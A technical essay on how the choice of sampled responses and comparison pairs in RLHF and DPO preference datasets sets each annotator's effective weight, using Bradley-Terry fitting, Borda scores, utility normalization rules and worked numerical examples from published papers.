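# How the choice of sampled responses in AI preference data changes the weight of each annotator

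## How sampled responses become a reward score

Developers train AI language models partly on people's choices between model responses. An annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is best. The developer fits a scoring rule to many thousands of these choices, then adjusts the language model until it tends to write responses with high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

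Some annotators prefer short answers and others thorough ones, and they disagree more deeply on moral or political prompts. The scoring rule still gives each response a single number, so fitting it determines how much each annotator's preferences count, often without anyone having chosen those weights. The weights depend partly on the annotators' votes and partly on which responses the developer gave them to vote on.

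### From a prompt to a tuned model

The steps are easiest to follow in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, then generated several responses to each prompt in a larger set, mostly with the resulting model. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, which gave six pairwise comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

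The researchers used the comparisons from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score. In the last stage, the language model answered further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the model that had learned by imitation. No annotator takes part in this stage, so the reward model's scores are used in place of all the annotators' judgments, even on responses that none of them read.

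The candidate pool consists of the responses to a prompt from which comparisons come and the frequency of each response, written μ. A comparison pair is two responses that an annotator sees together, and ν is the frequency of each pair.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn votes into scores, developers commonly use a formula for paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the chance that an annotator prefers a is

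P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. At a gap of 0, the chance is even. The annotator has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response at a gap of 1, and a 99.3% chance at a gap of 5. Larger gaps add little, with the chance reaching only 99.8% at a gap of 6, so a strong preference and an overwhelming one produce almost the same votes.

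Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For each comparison the developer takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner, and adds these up:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose annotators compare responses a and b 100 times and prefer a 73 times. The sum of the votes' log-probabilities is largest when a's reward is about 1 higher than b's. At a gap of 5, each of the 27 votes for b would subtract about 5 from the sum, compared with 1.3 at a gap of 1, and the slightly better fit to the 73 votes for a would not make up for it.

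Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so the votes don't determine where zero is. Ouyang and colleagues set zero by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. Responses used this way are called reference completions. The curve sets the unit, which is the gap at which votes split 73 to 27.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the formula against real votes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They grouped comparisons by score gap and checked how often the higher-scoring response had won. A model trained only on helpfulness judgements matched the formula's curve very closely, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. These results are good evidence about annotators as a group but little evidence about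 any one annotator, because different combinations of individual preferences can produce the same 73 to 27 split.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one of those ways. In its derivation, each response has a single true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the sum fully determines the annotator's choice. The 73% is then the share of people who pick response a. On another reading, each annotator's choice varies, and each would pick response a in 73 out of 100 repeated comparisons. One vote per person isn't enough to tell the two readings apart, and neither are agreement rates. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but identical annotators who each picked the better response of every pair with 84% probability would agree about as often.

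Sun and colleagues also note that the data are sparse. Public leaderboards of language models use the same formula, but they compare each model thousands of times. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared once, with one other response, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. The neural network has to infer the rest from features of the text, so a response's score depends largely on how other annotators judged similar responses to other prompts.

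Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO scores a response by a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses through the same Bradley–Terry formula. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats DPO and RLHF as equivalent, assuming that the language model can produce any distribution over responses. To the extent that real models come close to this, what holds for the fitted reward also holds for DPO.

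### What the developer chooses before anyone votes

Before annotators see any responses, the people building the dataset choose which models write them, what settings those models use, how many responses each prompt gets, and which responses appear side by side. They also decide which annotator judges each pair and which comparisons to leave out of the data.

Preference datasets differ in where their responses come from. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to make the responses more diverse. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered judgements on responses from the latest model, because a reward model is less accurate on text unlike its training data. The pool of responses therefore changed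 as the model improved. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgements, used a wider pool of 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt.

For 52,000 of the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's data, the researchers generated many responses, most often 16, scored them with an earlier preference model and kept the best. Annotators in that round therefore chose between responses that a model trained on earlier annotators' choices had already scored highly. An annotator whose preferences differed from those of the earlier annotators would have seen fewer responses they liked.

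The number of responses in a ranking determines how many pairwise comparisons it produces. In InstructGPT, a nine-response ranking produced six times as many comparisons as a four-response one. Ouyang and colleagues divided each ranking's contribution by its number of pairs, so that every ranking counted once. They processed each ranking as a unit because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons together, not to be fair to annotators. The division is still a weighting rule, because without it annotators who ranked longer lists would have more influence.

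The choice of which responses to pair also matters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its operators deliberately concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the ranking was least certain. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it makes ν far from uniform. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an optimization problem. In one experiment, the researchers generated two responses for each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting comparisons for DPO training. In another, they started with a fixed set of 175 prompts and chose which candidate responses to compare.

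Developers filter out some comparisons after annotators have made them. Anthropic asked annotators how strongly they preferred the winner, discarded comparisons at the weakest level, and weighted the rest equally. Meta kept four levels of strength and used them to train the reward model, requiring a wider score gap when an annotator marked a response "significantly better" than when it was only slightly better. Meta also overrode annotators in its safety data by dropping every comparison in which they had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. It reasoned that people would prefer the safer response. The HelpSteer3 team asked three to five people to judge each sample, then excluded samples where even the three closest judgements were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This may improve quality, but it also removes the cases where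 annotators disagree most.

Which annotators judge which responses is often a side effect of recruitment. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test meant partly to find people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. When Anthropic's researchers drew up their list of preferred workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Annotators for Anthropic and Meta also wrote their own prompts, so each mostly judged answers to their own questions. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from the chosen response, so an annotator's first choice shaped all the later pairs. Two annotators who opened with the same question could soon be judging quite different texts.

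### AI judges and present practice

In several recent pipelines, a language model chooses which sampled responses to compare. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses from the model they were about to tune. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Of the six possible pairs, the developers normally kept only the highest-scoring response paired with the lowest, and only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also excluded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. Prompts whose four responses received similar scores were therefore dropped from the helpfulness data.

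The Allen Institute for AI built preference pairs for the reasoning version of its open model from the responses of two other models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took the chosen response to each of 200,000 prompts from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. No person or model compared the two responses, so the choice of models alone determined which was preferred. The developers used this method because training Olmo further to imitate the large model's responses made it worse, while training it on the contrast with the small model's poor responses made it better. For the version without extended reasoning, they added pairs that a language model had judged.

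When one judge replaces human annotators, there are no longer groups of annotators to balance against each other, and the judge's leaning determines which response is preferred where users would disagree. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) offers some evidence that such leanings carry over to the trained model. The developers of Tülu 3, another open model, had GPT-4o rate responses from a pool of 22 models and used the top-rated response as the chosen one. In product categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tülu's base model favoured, DPO training moved Tülu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14), although the preference data contained almost no comparisons of those brands. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from one pipeline and Parikh queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

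People still make some of the judgements. The HelpSteer3 judgements are human, and in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) an in-house reward model scored the responses for writing tasks, while people built and annotated the instruction-following pairs manually. None of these reports describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now generate, pair and filter responses for their leading commercial models, and the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers of 2022 are too old to be a guide. Working out how much a group of annotators counts in one of those systems would require the candidate pool for each prompt, how often each pair appears, the rules for dropping comparisons and a record of who judged what.

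### One score for people who disagree

Gölz and colleagues describe a pooled reward model, which a developer fits to all annotators' choices together, as the utility function of a "mythical user", the single imaginary person whose preferences best explain everyone's votes. Suppose two groups of equal size judge responses a and b. Everyone in the first group has a utility for a that is higher by 5, and everyone in the second has a utility for b that is higher by 1. By the figures above, a wins 99.3% of the votes in the first group and 27% in the second, or about 63% overall. The fitted model therefore scores a higher than b by 0.54. This gap matches neither group's utility gap, nor their average, which is 2 in favor of a if the two groups' units are comparable at all.

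With only two responses, showing the pair more often to both groups would only make the estimate more precise. Adding a third response, c, gives three win rates to match, but the three scores contain only two independent gaps. If all annotators had the same utilities, one set of scores would reproduce all three win rates, whichever pairs the developer showed most. When annotators differ, usually no set of scores can do that. Because every comparison adds a term to the likelihood, the fitted scores tend to match the win rates most closely for the pairs that appear most often.

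Suppose the two groups of annotators disagree, each supplies half the comparisons, and every annotator would answer any given pair as before. The developer changes only which models write the responses or how often some pairs appear. Can those changes alter how much each group counts?

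## What an annotator's effective weight is

Nominal weight, a group's share of the comparisons, is easy to calculate but a poor guide to the group's influence. The two groups above have equal nominal weights. If everyone in the first group had their utility gap in favor of a rise from 5 to 6, the fitted gap between a and b would grow by only about 0.01. If everyone in the second group became indifferent, so that their gap in favor of b fell from 1 to 0, the fitted gap would grow by 0.54. Both changes are one unit, but the second group's would have about 60 times the effect.

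Effective weight is how far the aggregate margin between two responses (the difference between their combined scores) moves for each unit of an annotator's utility difference between them. The simplest case is a combined score R that is a weighted sum of two annotators' utilities:

R(y) = w_A·u_A(y) + w_B·u_B(y).

The margin between responses a and b is then

R(a) − R(b) = w_A·[u_A(a) − u_A(b)] + w_B·[u_B(a) − u_B(b)],

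so the effective weights are w_A and w_B, whichever two responses a and b are. Doubling both weights would double every margin and leave the ranking alone, so only their ratio affects which response wins. In a pooled reward model the weights also vary from pair to pair, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as gaps grow.

Educational testers draw a similar distinction when they combine the parts of an exam into one mark. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) analyzes a test in which 100 multiple-choice questions make up 60% of the score range and four longer questions make up the rest. The multiple-choice part accounts for 58% of the variance in candidates' true scores, but only 32% of the variance from measurement error. Brennan calls these shares effective weights. They measure a part's total contribution, which depends on how widely its scores spread,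 whereas effective weight as defined above is a rate per unit of utility. Variance shares also work poorly as weights for people who disagree, because one person's share can be negative.

Effective weight is a different issue from reliability. Some systems limit the influence of people who may be careless or dishonest, since their votes may not reflect anyone's real preferences. For example, *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) presents a voting method in which discarding any one voter's scores changes each result by no more than a set amount. Effective weight still matters when all annotators are careful and honest but want different things.

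Effective weight also differs from voting power. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defines voting power as the probability that a person's vote decides an election when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. In a majority vote, three people with 49, 49 and 2 votes have equal voting power because any two can outvote the third, even though the first two each have 24.5 times the weight of the last.

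### Why utilities have no common unit

Suppose that two annotators, A and B, value three responses to a prompt as follows.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B's utility | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The numbers come from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025), which uses them to show that sampling y3 more often can change whether DPO ranks y1 or y2 higher.

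In the standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities summarize how a person would choose between gambles. A is indifferent between y3 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of y1 and a 40% chance of y2, because 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. B is indifferent between y3 and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of y2 and a five-in-six chance of y1. These choices determine where y3 stands between each annotator's best and worst responses, but not the size of the numbers. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten, or adding 100 to each, wouldn't change any of A's choices between gambles.

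We therefore can't compare A's gap of 5 between y1 and y2 with B's opposite gap of 6 from their choices alone. Adding their utilities requires an exchange rate, w_A/w_B. A's favorite, y1, beats B's favorite, y2, if 5w_A is greater than 6w_B, which means one unit of A's utility counts for more than 1.2 units of B's.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's combined preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern rules, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights the theorem does not specify.

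Shirali and colleagues give annotators equal weights, so y2 wins with an average utility of 5, against 4.5 for y1 and 4 for y3. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the votes. Bradley–Terry votes depend only on the differences between an annotator's scores, so adding 10 to all of A's scores would not affect the votes. It could, however, change which response maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator. It would not change the ranking by weighted sum, because every response's sum would shift by the same amount.

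The unit in this argument comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it measures how consistently an annotator chooses. Using it to compare how much annotators care requires a further assumption, since an annotator who chooses erratically may still care a great deal.

### Normalizing by range and by standard deviation

Another way to set the exchange rate is to rescale each annotator's utilities to a common range or spread. Shirali and colleagues don't do this with their example, so the following calculations are original but use their utilities.

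Range normalization sets each annotator's worst response to 0 and best to 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give that name to the rule that adds up these rescaled utilities. A's range is 5 and B's is 6, so their effective weights are 1/5 and 1/6. A's utilities for y1, y2 and y3 become 1, 0 and 0.6, and B's become 0, 1 and 0.17. The totals are 1, 1 and 0.77, so y1 and y2 tie.

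The second method, often called variance normalization, divides each annotator's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the utilities typically lie from their average. Every annotator then has the same variance. If each response counts equally, the standard deviation is 2.05 for A and 2.62 for B. The ratio of A's weight to B's is therefore 1.28, just above the threshold of 1.2, so y1 wins.

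Now suppose the developer samples a fourth response, y4, worth −4 to A and 4 to B. A's range doubles from 5 to 10, which halves A's weight, and B's range stays at 6. y1 now gets half a point more than y2 from A but a full point less from B. The totals are 1 for y1, 1.5 for y2, 0.97 for y3 and 0.17 for y4, so y2 wins.

Standard-deviation normalization also switches to y2. A's standard deviation rises to 3.77, while B's falls to 2.35 because y4 is near the middle of B's utilities. B therefore gains weight per unit of utility, and A loses it.

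| Rule | A's weight ÷ B's, three responses | Winner | A's weight ÷ B's, with y4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per unit | 1.00 | y2 | 1.00 | y2 |
| Range normalization | 1.20 | y1 and y2 tie | 0.60 | y2 |
| Standard-deviation normalization | 1.28 | y1 | 0.62 | y2 |

Neither annotator has changed their mind about y1 or y2, and y4 is a dominated option because both annotators prefer y2 to it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting such options, and credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with making this point in 1951.

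Some added responses don't affect range normalization. Peitler and Schlag call an option "comparable" when every person values it no higher than their best existing option and no lower than their worst, so adding one leaves every range unchanged. It can still change the result under standard-deviation normalization. If the fourth response were instead worth 1 to A and 3 to B, equal to each one's existing minimum, y1 and y2 would still tie under range normalization, but the winner under standard-deviation normalization would switch from y1 to y2.

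### Two standards of equality

Whether y4 took weight away from A depends on what equality means. One standard is equal weight per unit of utility, which requires w_A = w_B once there is a common unit. By this standard y4 did take weight from A, because each unit of A's utility now moves the total half as far. The other standard is equal total influence over the candidate pool, which requires weight times the spread of utilities (measured by range, standard deviation or something similar) to be the same for each annotator. A has lost nothing by this standard, since A's contribution to the total still ranges from 0 to 1, as B's does.

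If the developer had kept the old weights of 1/5 and 1/6 after adding y4, A's contribution would have spanned two points and B's one. By the standard of equal total influence, A would have gained weight. Calling a change in the candidate pool a "reweighting" of annotators is therefore a criticism only relative to one of these standards.

The case for equal weight per unit is that the strength of people's preferences should matter. A may barely mind which of two poems a model writes, while B, who is ill, may care a lot about the wording of medical advice. If each annotator's utilities had the same spread on every prompt, B would get no more say over the medical advice than over the poem. Peitler and Schlag retell a starker case by the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer option x because it gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but under x the fifth child dies of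 an illness that option y would cure. With only x and y in the pool, range normalization gives every child a gap of 1 between the two options, and x wins four to one.

By contrast, Peitler and Schlag conclude from the case that the pool was too small. If we add the four outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead, the first four children's preference for an extra toy becomes a very small part of their range, and option y wins under range normalization too. Dhillon and Mertens quote a similar argument that evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's has to come from how each compares the two options with further ones. On this view, y4 adds information by showing that A's dislike of y2 is mild compared with A's dislike of some other responses.

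Equal total influence doesn't need a common unit, and it prevents anyone from dominating the result by having, or reporting, very strong preferences. Allouah and colleagues point out that junior peer reviewers may stick to "weak accept" and "weak reject" while others routinely use the strong versions, so a wide spread of scores may reflect a reviewer's style more than their convictions. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that researchers in computational social choice routinely assume normalized utilities, and that many bounds on distortion depend on this assumption. Aziz also asks why normalized utilities matter if people's real utilities differ in scale.

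The best reason to give annotators equal say is probably fairness. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who write mainly about weighing rival moral theories, distinguish claiming that people's utilities have equal spreads from choosing to treat the spreads as equal so that nobody has undue influence. They also consider the objection that some theories may have more at stake than others, and that it's possible to be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Annotators are people, so the second point doesn't count against giving them equal say, but the first still does, because some of them may really have more at stake.

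Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can work without a common unit, be unaffected by the choice of options, and also meet some basic conditions: combined preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern rules, the group follows its members when they agree, and it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. If removing options may change how the rest compare, Peitler and Schlag's remaining axioms lead to range normalization over the options on offer. If preferences about options not on offer may count, the axioms lead to range normalization over every possible option, the rule that Dhillon and Mertens had reached by another route. Dhillon and Mertens also weaken Arrow's independence condition, chiefly by letting the strength of people's preferences affect the group's ranking. A developer with a trustworthy common unit could avoid the problem, since the proof assumes that the rule uses only each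 person's own preferences.

### Which spread to equalize

Supporters of equal total influence still have to choose a measure of influence. The range of an annotator's scores depends only on the two most extreme responses. Given ten responses, one annotator might find five equally acceptable and the other five equally unacceptable, while a second loves one, hates one and places the other eight exactly halfway between. After range normalization, the first annotator contributes a full point to the margin in 25 of the 45 possible pairs, and the second does so in one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use contrasts like this to argue against range normalization. Standard-deviation normalization narrows the difference by giving the second annotator a little over twice the first one's weight per unit of range-normalized score.

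They offer two formal arguments for using variance. The first treats an annotator's utilities as a point in space, with one dimension per response. Someone who is indifferent between all the responses lies on a diagonal line and has no influence, so distance from that line is a natural measure of influence. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities. The argument isn't decisive, as they acknowledge, because another standard distance measure leads to range normalization instead.

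The second argument returns to voting power. If one annotator is given a little extra weight and we don't know what the others want, the chance that this reverses the choice between two responses is proportional to the annotator's utility gap between them. The annotator's gain from a reversal is also proportional to the gap, so the expected gain grows with the square of the gap. Equalizing the average squared gap across annotators means equalizing the variance. If only the chance of a reversal mattered, the right measure would be the average gap. The result depends on strong assumptions of ignorance, including that a response's chance of being available is independent of which others are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor variance only tentatively, which seems right.

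They more firmly prefer one scale per person across all the choices that might arise. Normalizing separately within each choice can produce cycles, because with only two options every such method reduces to majority voting. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses c, b, a, 30% rank them a, c, b, and the rest rank them b, a, c. If the developer normalizes within each pair, b beats a by 70 to 30, c beats b by 70 to 30, and a beats c by 60 to 40. A single scale can also reflect that someone cares more about some choices than others.

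Such a scale requires a probability for each option that might come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior beliefs, fixed in advance. In preference data, the readily available substitute is μ, the frequency of each response in the candidate pool, which the developer controls. Peitler and Schlag object to a related approach that leaves the reference set unrestricted, because a planner could justify almost any decision by handpicking the set. The example above shows how easily this can happen under range normalization, since adding y4 made y2 the winner. If the developer had instead added a response worth 4 to A and −3 to B, B's range would have doubled to 12 and y1 would have won, although both annotators prefer y1 to the added response.

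## How the candidate pool sets weights in one pooled reward model

Changes to the candidate pool can alter how much each group of annotators counts. A pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the pool. The score is named after the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A response's rank therefore depends on the other responses in the pool as well as on what annotators think of it.

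In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for pairs chosen uniformly at random. They credit Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results from 2014, which did not cover hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this term for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO and to pools in which some responses are more frequent than others. Later work treats the result as established. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the proof, and An and Du's review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), uses the result as its main example of a training objective that amounts to a voting rule.

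### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from μ, gives each pair to an annotator chosen at random, and collects unlimited votes. Write P(a beats y) for the share of votes that a wins against y. Apart from a constant factor, the average log-likelihood of a comparison is

Σ_a Σ_y μ(a)·μ(y)·P(a beats y)·log σ(r(a) − r(y)).

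Raising a's score makes its wins more probable under the model and its losses less probable. At the best fit these two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out the derivative gives the fitting equation, which holds for every response a in the pool:

Σ_y μ(y)·σ(r(a) − r(y)) = Σ_y μ(y)·P(a beats y).

The right-hand side is a's Borda score, B(a). The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for a against the same pool. The fit therefore gets every response's overall win rate right, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. (When the developer happens to draw the same response twice, both sides count it as half a win.)

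Replacing r(a) on the left with a variable t gives the curve Σ_y μ(y)·σ(t − r(y)), which is the same for every response and always rises with t. Each response's fitted score is the value of t at which the curve reaches that response's Borda score, so a higher Borda score always means a higher fitted score. This argument works only if the curve never goes flat. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a variant whose curve can have flat stretches, so two responses with different fitted scores can have the same Borda count.

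The derivation holds even if no single set of scores could explain the votes. It does assume that the model can give each response any score, whereas a neural network has to infer scores from features of the text. A response that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on the squared scores, which does not change the ranking when all pairs are equally likely. If some responses appear more often than others, the penalty would pull the scores of rare responses towards zero more strongly than those of common ones, and could change a close ranking.

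Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result by fitting a model to synthetic votes on responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every annotator's utility for a response equaled its number. At 0.8 and above, half the annotators valued a response at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops there from about 0.89 to 0.45 because half the annotators rank those responses last. The fitted scores closely matched the Borda score rather than the average utility.

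DPO increases the Borda winner's probability by the largest factor, but that response may still not become the most likely one if the starting model rarely produced it.

### The weight of one annotator on one pair

The Borda score is an average over annotators, so we can split it into their contributions. Let n_i be annotator i's nominal weight and r_i(y) their utility for response y, in the unit of the Bradley–Terry formula. If each annotator votes according to that formula, the Borda margin between a and b is

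B(a) − B(b) = Σ_i n_i · Σ_y μ(y)·[σ(r_i(a) − r_i(y)) − σ(r_i(b) − r_i(y))].

The bracket compares how often a and b would each beat y in annotator i's eyes. Dividing annotator i's contribution by their utility gap gives their effective weight on this pair:

w_i(a, b) = n_i · Σ_y μ(y)·[σ(r_i(a) − r_i(y)) − σ(r_i(b) − r_i(y))] / (r_i(a) − r_i(b)).

With these weights, the Borda margin is the sum of w_i(a, b)·[r_i(a) − r_i(b)] over annotators. Unlike the weights in the previous section's sum, these vary with the pair, the annotator's own utilities and μ. Dividing the Borda margin by the average slope of the curve between the two fitted scores gives the gap between those scores. This slope is the same for all annotators, so it doesn't affect their relative weights.

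The formula averages over an annotator's whole utility gap. For the two groups described earlier, with gaps of 5 and 1 and a pool of only a and b, it gives the second group 2.3 times the weight of the first. This ratio is smaller than the ratio between the effects of changing each group's gap by one unit, because the average includes the first units of the first group's gap, which affect its votes far more than the last ones.

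The bracket is easiest to interpret if annotators always choose the response they value more, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' model. It then equals 1 if y falls between a and b in the annotator's ranking, one half if y is a or b, and 0 otherwise. An annotator's influence on the choice between a and b is therefore the share of the pool that they rank between the two, plus half the share that a and b make up. Siththaranjan and colleagues put this in terms of percentiles, defining a response's Borda score as its average percentile within the pool across annotators' rankings.

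One of their examples shows how much this can matter. Three groups of annotators value three responses as follows.

| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Response a has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. But if the three responses are equally frequent, the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so the pooled model ranks b first. The 30% group ranks c between b and a, so every comparison with c adds to that group's influence. The other groups rank c below both or above both, so comparisons with c add nothing to theirs. The weight formula implies that a would come first if c made up less than a quarter of the pool.

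This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. An annotator who prefers a to b can gain influence over that choice by falsely ranking other responses between them.

### Saturation

Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula are less consistent, so the rule is weaker but works in the same direction. We learn little about a group's view of a and b from comparisons with y if the group would almost always choose y over both of them, or almost always choose either of them over y. The outcome is already nearly certain, so swapping a for b hardly changes it. This effect is called saturation.

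Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equal groups value summaries by length. The first group assigns a utility of 4 to short summaries, 1 to medium ones and 0 to long ones. The second assigns 0 to short summaries, 1 to medium ones and 4 to long ones. The third assigns 1 to medium summaries and 0 to the others.

In direct comparisons, the first group prefers medium summaries to long ones 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split. Against short summaries, medium wins 4.7% of this group's votes and long wins 1.8%, a difference of 2.9 points. Comparisons with short summaries therefore reflect about an eighth as much of the group's preference for medium over long as direct comparisons do. If short summaries went from 0% to 90% of the pool, the group's weight on the choice between medium and long would fall to about a fifth of what it was. The ranking would not change in this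 case, because the group that prefers long summaries would lose the same amount of influence.

Saturation also explains why medium summaries win when the pool is balanced, even though their average utility is 1 and the others' is 1.33. The groups with strong favorites have utility gaps so large that the last units of the gap barely affect their votes. When medium summaries are compared with long ones, the third group has 1.8 times as much weight per unit of utility as the group that loves long summaries. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

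Whether a pooled model should give more weight to stronger preferences depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The poorer users need that information badly, but the pooled model gives little extra weight to how strongly they need it and learns to leave the grants out. The researchers also warn that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

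The pool would stop mattering if annotators' choices were far from certain. Near zero, the Bradley–Terry curve is almost a straight line with a slope of a quarter. If all of an annotator's utility gaps are small, the bracket is about a quarter of the gap between a and b, whichever y is on the other side, and the effective weight is about n_i/4. Annotators with the same nominal weight then get equal weight per unit of utility, and the pooled model ranks by average utility. The pool matters because the curve bends, and its effect is greatest where some annotators have very firm preferences.

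### How a third response changes the winner

In the running example, A values y1, y2 and y3 at 6, 1 and 4, and B values them at 3, 9 and 4. When annotators compare y1 with y2, A picks y1 99.3% of the time and B picks y2 99.8% of the time, so y2 wins 50.2% of the votes. Both annotators pick their preferred response almost every time, so the vote is nearly tied even though the gap between B's values is larger.

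Comparisons with y3 are less certain. A picks y1 over y3 88% of the time and y2 over y3 only 5% of the time, an 83-point difference in favor of y1. B picks y1 over y3 27% of the time and y2 over y3 99% of the time, a 72-point difference in favor of y2. With the two annotators combined, y1 beats y3 with 57.5% of the votes and y2 beats y3 with 52.0%.

Each comparison with y3 therefore helps y1 by 5.5 points, while direct comparisons help y2 by only 0.2. These effects cancel out when y3 makes up 3.7% of the pool. Shirali and colleagues report that when y1 and y2 are equally frequent, raising y3's share from 2% to 4% switches DPO's preference from y2 to y1. The formula reproduces this switch. The split between y1 and y2 doesn't matter here, because drawing either as the opponent has the same effect on the margin.

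As before, y1 wins whenever A's weight is more than 1.2 times B's. The formula gives the following weights for different pools, where y4 is the response from the previous section that is worth −4 to A and 4 to B.

| Candidate pool | A's weight ÷ B's | Higher of y1 and y2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1 and y2 only | 1.19 | y2 |
| 2% y3 | 1.195 | y2 |
| 4% y3 | 1.201 | y1 |
| y1, y2 and y3 equally | 1.27 | y1 |
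| 90% y3 | 1.37 | y1 |
| y1, y2 and a response worth 2 to both, equally | 1.61 | y1 |
| y1, y2, y3 and y4 equally | 0.90 | y2 |

The margins behind the switch between 2% and 4% are tiny. At 2%, y2 leads by a tenth of a percentage point, and at 4%, y1 leads by less than a fiftieth of a percentage point. A real dataset would rarely be large enough to detect such small differences.

The last two pools in the table give firmer evidence. Shirali and colleagues consider a response worth 2 to both annotators, which is neither's favorite. A ranks it between y1 and y2, but B ranks it below both, so it adds much more to A's influence than to B's. When the three responses are equally frequent, y1 leads y2 by seven points, with Borda scores of 0.62 and 0.55. Adding y4 to the original three has the opposite effect. A values y4 far less than y1 or y2 and almost always prefers either one to it, while B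 ranks it between them. A's weight relative to B's falls from 1.27 to 0.90, and y2 takes an eight-point lead.

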